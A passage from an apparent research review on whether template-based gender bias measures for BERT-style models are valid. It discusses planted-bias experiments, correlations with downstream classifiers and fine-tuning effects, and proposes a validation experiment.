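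Templates could describe the work instead of using job titles. *EuroGEST* (2025) does something comparable for general gender stereotypes in 30 languages. It places a gender-neutral sentence inside a masculine or feminine frame that professional translators checked. In seven of the languages, the frames needed nouns such as "man" and "woman" because pronouns would not work. For professions, a German template could combine somebody's "brother" or "sister" with "repairs pipes", since the verb is the same for both. However, a description may not match any single category in the employment statistics, which makes the workforce target harder to use.

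Replacing templates with natural sentences does not solve the problem on its own. Yu and colleagues took sentences from translated TED talks and measured how often a model preferred the male version to the female one. They created the pairs in two ways, one using a word list and the other using the model's own predictions. For English, Chinese and Spanish, the two methods gave opposite directions of bias. The Spanish model, for instance, preferred the male version in 42% of pairs with one method and 51% with the other.

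Some researchers have changed the definition of bias. Delobelle and colleagues describe an evaluation of a Dutch model in which links between pronouns and job titles counted as normal grammar and a general preference for male pronouns counted as the bias. Shrestha and Srinivasan do the reverse, dividing by the prior to remove the general preference and measuring the links as bias. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) proposes a test of how systems rank job titles, which is closer to what a recruitment program does.

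Researchers should first check that any new probe can distinguish professions known to differ in gender balance. Bartl and colleagues could recognise the failure in German only because they included male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced professions and saw the same pattern in all three groups. For a German model, the comparison should also use German employment figures, because their German list was translated from professions chosen using US statistics.

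## Does the measure capture a bias that the model really has and that affects its use?

A bias score that stays the same across many templates can still be misleading. The probabilities at the blank may poorly reflect what the model has learned about gender and professions, or they may reflect it well but have little influence on how a program built on the model behaves. Researchers have studied these two possibilities with different experiments.

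### Planting a known bias

Nobody knows BERT's true gender distribution for nurses, so a measurement made with templates can't be checked against it. Schröder and colleagues avoided this problem by training known distributions into BERT. They gave each of 258 occupations a random probability of a male pronoun, so a nurse might have a 60% chance of "his". They put each occupation into 30 templates, such as "the nurse enjoyed [MASK] lunch", and drew "his" or "her" as the correct answer according to that probability. They then trained BERT-base on these sentences with only the pronouns hidden, so it had to learn how often each occupation went with each gender.

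Schröder and colleagues created 66 sets of planted male shares for occupations. They varied the average share, from 25% to 75%, and how much the share differed between occupations. They trained five models on each set, 330 in total.

To read the shares back, they put the occupations into 20 other templates and averaged the probabilities of the male and female pronouns. They then checked how well measures based on cosine similarity, which ignore these probabilities, followed the planted shares. WEAT's scores for individual occupations had an average correlation of only about 0.4 with the planted shares, and the results varied widely between models. Two other cosine-based measures averaged about 0.1 and 0. (Schröder and colleagues call these figures "R² correlations". If they are squares, 0.4 is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of 0.63.)

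The comparison favours the template readings, though, because Schröder and colleagues used those readings to help choose which models to include. They excluded any model whose readings had a correlation below 0.7 with the planted shares, assuming that it had not learned the bias well enough. They do not report how many models they excluded. Some of these may have learned the bias without showing it in the new templates, so we can't tell from the experiment how often template readings fail.

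The models also learned the planted bias by filling in blanks in short sentences about occupations, and the readings are taken in almost exactly the same way. BERT learned its original associations from books and Wikipedia, so a method that recovers the planted bias may do less well at recovering the original one.

### The closest test of a divergence

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, repeated the experiment with more varied sentences and added a divergence measure. They planted random gender shares for 100 occupations and then measured them with 82 templates that had a blank for gender. For each occupation, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence of both the planted and the measured shares from an even split. They chose it over the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it is symmetric.

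The two divergences had a correlation of 0.64 across occupations, as did SEAT, the version of WEAT for sentences. So when all the measures used the same test sentences, the template readings no longer had an advantage over SEAT, the better cosine-based measure, but they were more stable. Across models trained on the same planted shares, the template readings differed by about 29% on average, while SEAT's scores differed by more than 100% and often changed sign.

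This time Schröder and colleagues excluded no models. If the correlation between planted and recovered shares was below 0.85, they retrained the model up to five times and kept the best attempt. A correlation of 0.85 is easier to reach than it sounds, because every occupation had a majority of one gender, averaging about 75%. With the ranges they used, a measurement that identified only the majority gender, and not the size of the majority, would correlate at about 0.9 with the planted shares.

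The divergence from an even split depends only on the size of the majority. Its lower correlation therefore suggests that template readings are better at showing which gender a model favours than how strongly the model favours it. This is a problem for a measure of distance, especially one that uses three test templates instead of 82.

### Changing the model's general preference

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, introduced a different kind of bias into a model. They collected two million sentences with male words and two million with female words from news articles, and the same numbers from books. They then trained 11 versions of the model on mixtures ranging from all female to all male sentences, in steps of 10%. They argued that an accurate measure's scores should follow the proportion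 of male sentences.

The table shows the correlations for BERT and ALBERT, a smaller related model. AULA, a measure Kaneko and Bollegala developed earlier, scores whole sentences without hiding any words.

| Measure | BERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| StereoSet | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
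| AULA | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The score difference ranks last in every column, and Kaneko and colleagues conclude that it is not an accurate measure of gender bias. With only 11 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so the individual gaps between measures are uncertain, but the measures rank in nearly the same order in all four columns.

The same paper also reports contrary evidence. Kaneko and colleagues measured the probabilities of "he" and "she" in "[MASK] is a writer" and similar sentences about neutral occupations, and found that they closely followed the proportion of male sentences in the training data. After training on an equal mixture of male and female sentences, both pronouns had a probability of almost 0.5, compared with 0.48 for "he" and 0.28 for "she" in the original BERT.

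Dividing by the prior probably explains why the raw probabilities followed the mixture and the score difference did not. Kaneko and colleagues varied the model's general preference for "he" or "she", which this division is meant to remove. A score that works as intended should therefore correlate only weakly with the mixture in this test, but such a score can also miss most of the bias in a model trained only on sentences about men.

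None of these three experiments tested Shrestha and Srinivasan's divergence score. Schröder and colleagues' two experiments used probabilities without dividing by a prior. Kaneko and colleagues divided by the prior but did not calculate a divergence. None of the three experiments added up the ratios for many gendered words or compared a model with a workforce target.

### From the blank to an application

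Shrestha and Srinivasan checked that their retrained models still did well on general language tasks, but they did not check whether the models treated men and women more equally in any application. They mention that other researchers use benchmarks such as WinoBias to test whether results hold beyond the templates, but they do not report results on WinoBias.

Kurita and colleagues tested an application when they introduced the score difference. They used BERT's embeddings in a program that decides whether a pronoun in a Wikipedia passage refers to one of two named people or to neither. The training data contained 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns, and about 10% of each referred to neither person. The program nevertheless gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. Because the training data was balanced, Kurita and colleagues attribute this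 difference to BERT.

They then tested whether the score difference could predict these errors. They used a program to sort the vocabulary of the passages into 20 topics, and measured how male each topic was with the template "men are interested in ..." and its female counterpart. When a passage's topics were more male, the coreference program tended to give more probability to the answer that a female pronoun referred to no one, with a rank correlation of 0.207.

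The introduction to their paper describes the two as "highly correlated", which overstates the result. The correlation of 0.207 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. The test also used topics instead of professions, and passages on male-dominated topics may differ in other ways that make female pronouns harder to resolve, for example by naming fewer women.

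### Does the bias survive fine-tuning?

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, come closest to testing the profession templates in an application. They measured the difference between RoBERTa's scores for "she" and "he" for 28 occupations, with four templates that Shrestha and Srinivasan also use. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise people's occupations, using more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they compared how often the classifier was right about women and about men. It recognised male surgeons, for instance, more often than female ones.

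The score difference correlated with this gap at 0.43, so the template scores contained some information about where the classifier would treat men and women differently. With 28 occupations, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.69).

Steed and colleagues then changed the model before fine-tuning to see whether the classifier would change too. It hardly did:

- They applied a method that reduces bias in embeddings. The score differences shrank as intended, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's.
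- They replaced all of RoBERTa's parameters with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned from general text. After fine-tuning, the gaps for the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the normal model.

The share of women among an occupation's biographies predicted the classifier's success with women relative to men much better than the score difference did. In a statistical model, a 10% increase in that share was associated with a 6.5% increase in relative success, while a reduction of 0.3 in the score difference was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Steed and colleagues conclude that the correlation of 0.43 exists mainly because the general text and the biographies reflect the same culture.

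Balancing the number of men and women for each occupation barely changed the gaps either, presumably because biographies of male and female surgeons also differ in content.

Pre-training still has some effect, though. In a second test, Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, after deleting from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned certain social groups. The pre-trained model kept its original pattern of bias against these groups, while a model that started from random parameters lost it. They also cite an earlier study in which an extra round of bias-reducing training helped in later tasks.

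### Why are the correlations weak?

Other comparisons have produced mixed results. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) examined hundreds of models built on word embeddings and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. For masked language models, *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) reports weak and inconsistent correlations between scores on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA and bias in three applications. Applying the bias measures after fine-tuning did not consistently improve the correlations.

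One explanation is that the measures are poor. Random noise in a score lowers its correlation with other measures. For example, if only half of the variation in the template scores were real, a true correlation of 0.61 with an application would appear as 0.43.

A measure can also accurately capture a bias that has little bearing on how the model behaves in an application. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a bias measure correlated strongly with the behaviour of the biography classifier when both used the same biographies, but the correlation disappeared when the measure used a different dataset (r² = 0.025). Template sentences are always a different dataset from the one in the application, so the divergence may also fail to predict the model's behaviour there. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), which covers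 19 models, likewise finds that correlations depend on whether the bias measure and the application's evaluation use the same notion of bias.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) also supports this explanation, but only for some applications. It repeats the analysis by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for identifying whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed near zero for detecting hate speech.

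The other explanation is that the measures are adequate but fine-tuning overrides what they measure. The experiment with random parameters is the best evidence for this, because a model that was never pretrained can't inherit bias from pretraining. If this is the main reason, even a perfect measure of BERT's associations would be of little use for predicting the bias of a fine-tuned classifier, and retraining BERT towards an equal target would do little to make the classifier fairer.

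Both explanations are probably partly true, and their relative importance should depend on the application. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of biographies gives a model plenty of opportunity to learn new associations. A system that uses BERT's embeddings unchanged, like the one Kurita and colleagues tested, has less opportunity to do so. Schröder and colleagues also expect bias from pre-training to persist in such systems, but they did not test this.

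*Bias in Language Models* (2024) points out that a comparison of bias before and after fine-tuning is hard to apply to models that people prompt instead of fine-tune. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) finds that autoregressive models' bias in resolving pronouns is highly correlated before and after prompting. This is plausible because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. But the study measures bias on the same kind of task both times, so it shows that the bias persists but doesn't show that a template score can predict it.

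### An experiment that would test the divergence

An extension of the planted-bias method could test the divergence score directly and also separate the two explanations for weak correlations. It would have four steps:

1. Assign random gender shares to the professions, unrelated to the real ones, and train copies of BERT on varied natural sentences with these shares. Separately vary how often men appear in sentences that mention no profession, to change the model's general preference.
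2. Check on new sentences from the same source whether each model has learned its shares. Report the results for every model, including those that learned poorly.
3. Calculate the divergence by the full procedure, with templates and gendered words that did not occur in the training. Use the planted shares as the target distribution, so that the score should be close to zero for a model that has learned them.
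4. Fine-tune the same models to recognise occupations from biographies, with a gender-swapped copy of every biography in the training data. Then measure how much the classifier's accuracy changes when only the gender of a new biography changes.

The third step matters because the earlier experiments relied on correlations, which cannot detect a consistent exaggeration. Suppose a model has learned that 80% of people in a profession are men, which is odds of 4 to 1, but the procedure always squares the odds and so predicts 94%. The recovered and planted shares would still correlate strongly across professions. But for this profession, the divergence from the planted share would be 0.057 instead of zero, and the divergence from the equal target would be 0.377 instead of 0.112.

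The fourth step uses gender-swapped copies because balancing the numbers of men and women was not enough in the study by Steed and colleagues. With the copies, the fine-tuning data contains no link between occupation and gender, so any link the classifier makes should come from the planted bias. A second run with ordinary biographies would show how much of that link remains when the task data has its own bias.

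The possible outcomes have different implications:

| Does the divergence recover the planted shares? | Does the classifier's gap follow the planted shares? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The measure works and the bias carries over |
| Yes | No | The measure works, but fine-tuning overrides the bias |
| No | Yes | The bias carries over, but the measure misses it |
| No | No | The measure fails and the bias does not carry over |

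Nobody knows what bias an ordinary pre-trained model had to begin with, so studies of such models can't distinguish a bias that fine-tuning has overridden from one that the measure has missed. The experiment would also be feasible, since Schröder and colleagues trained each of their 330 models on fewer than 8,000 short sentences. Using natural sentences would require more data but no new technique.
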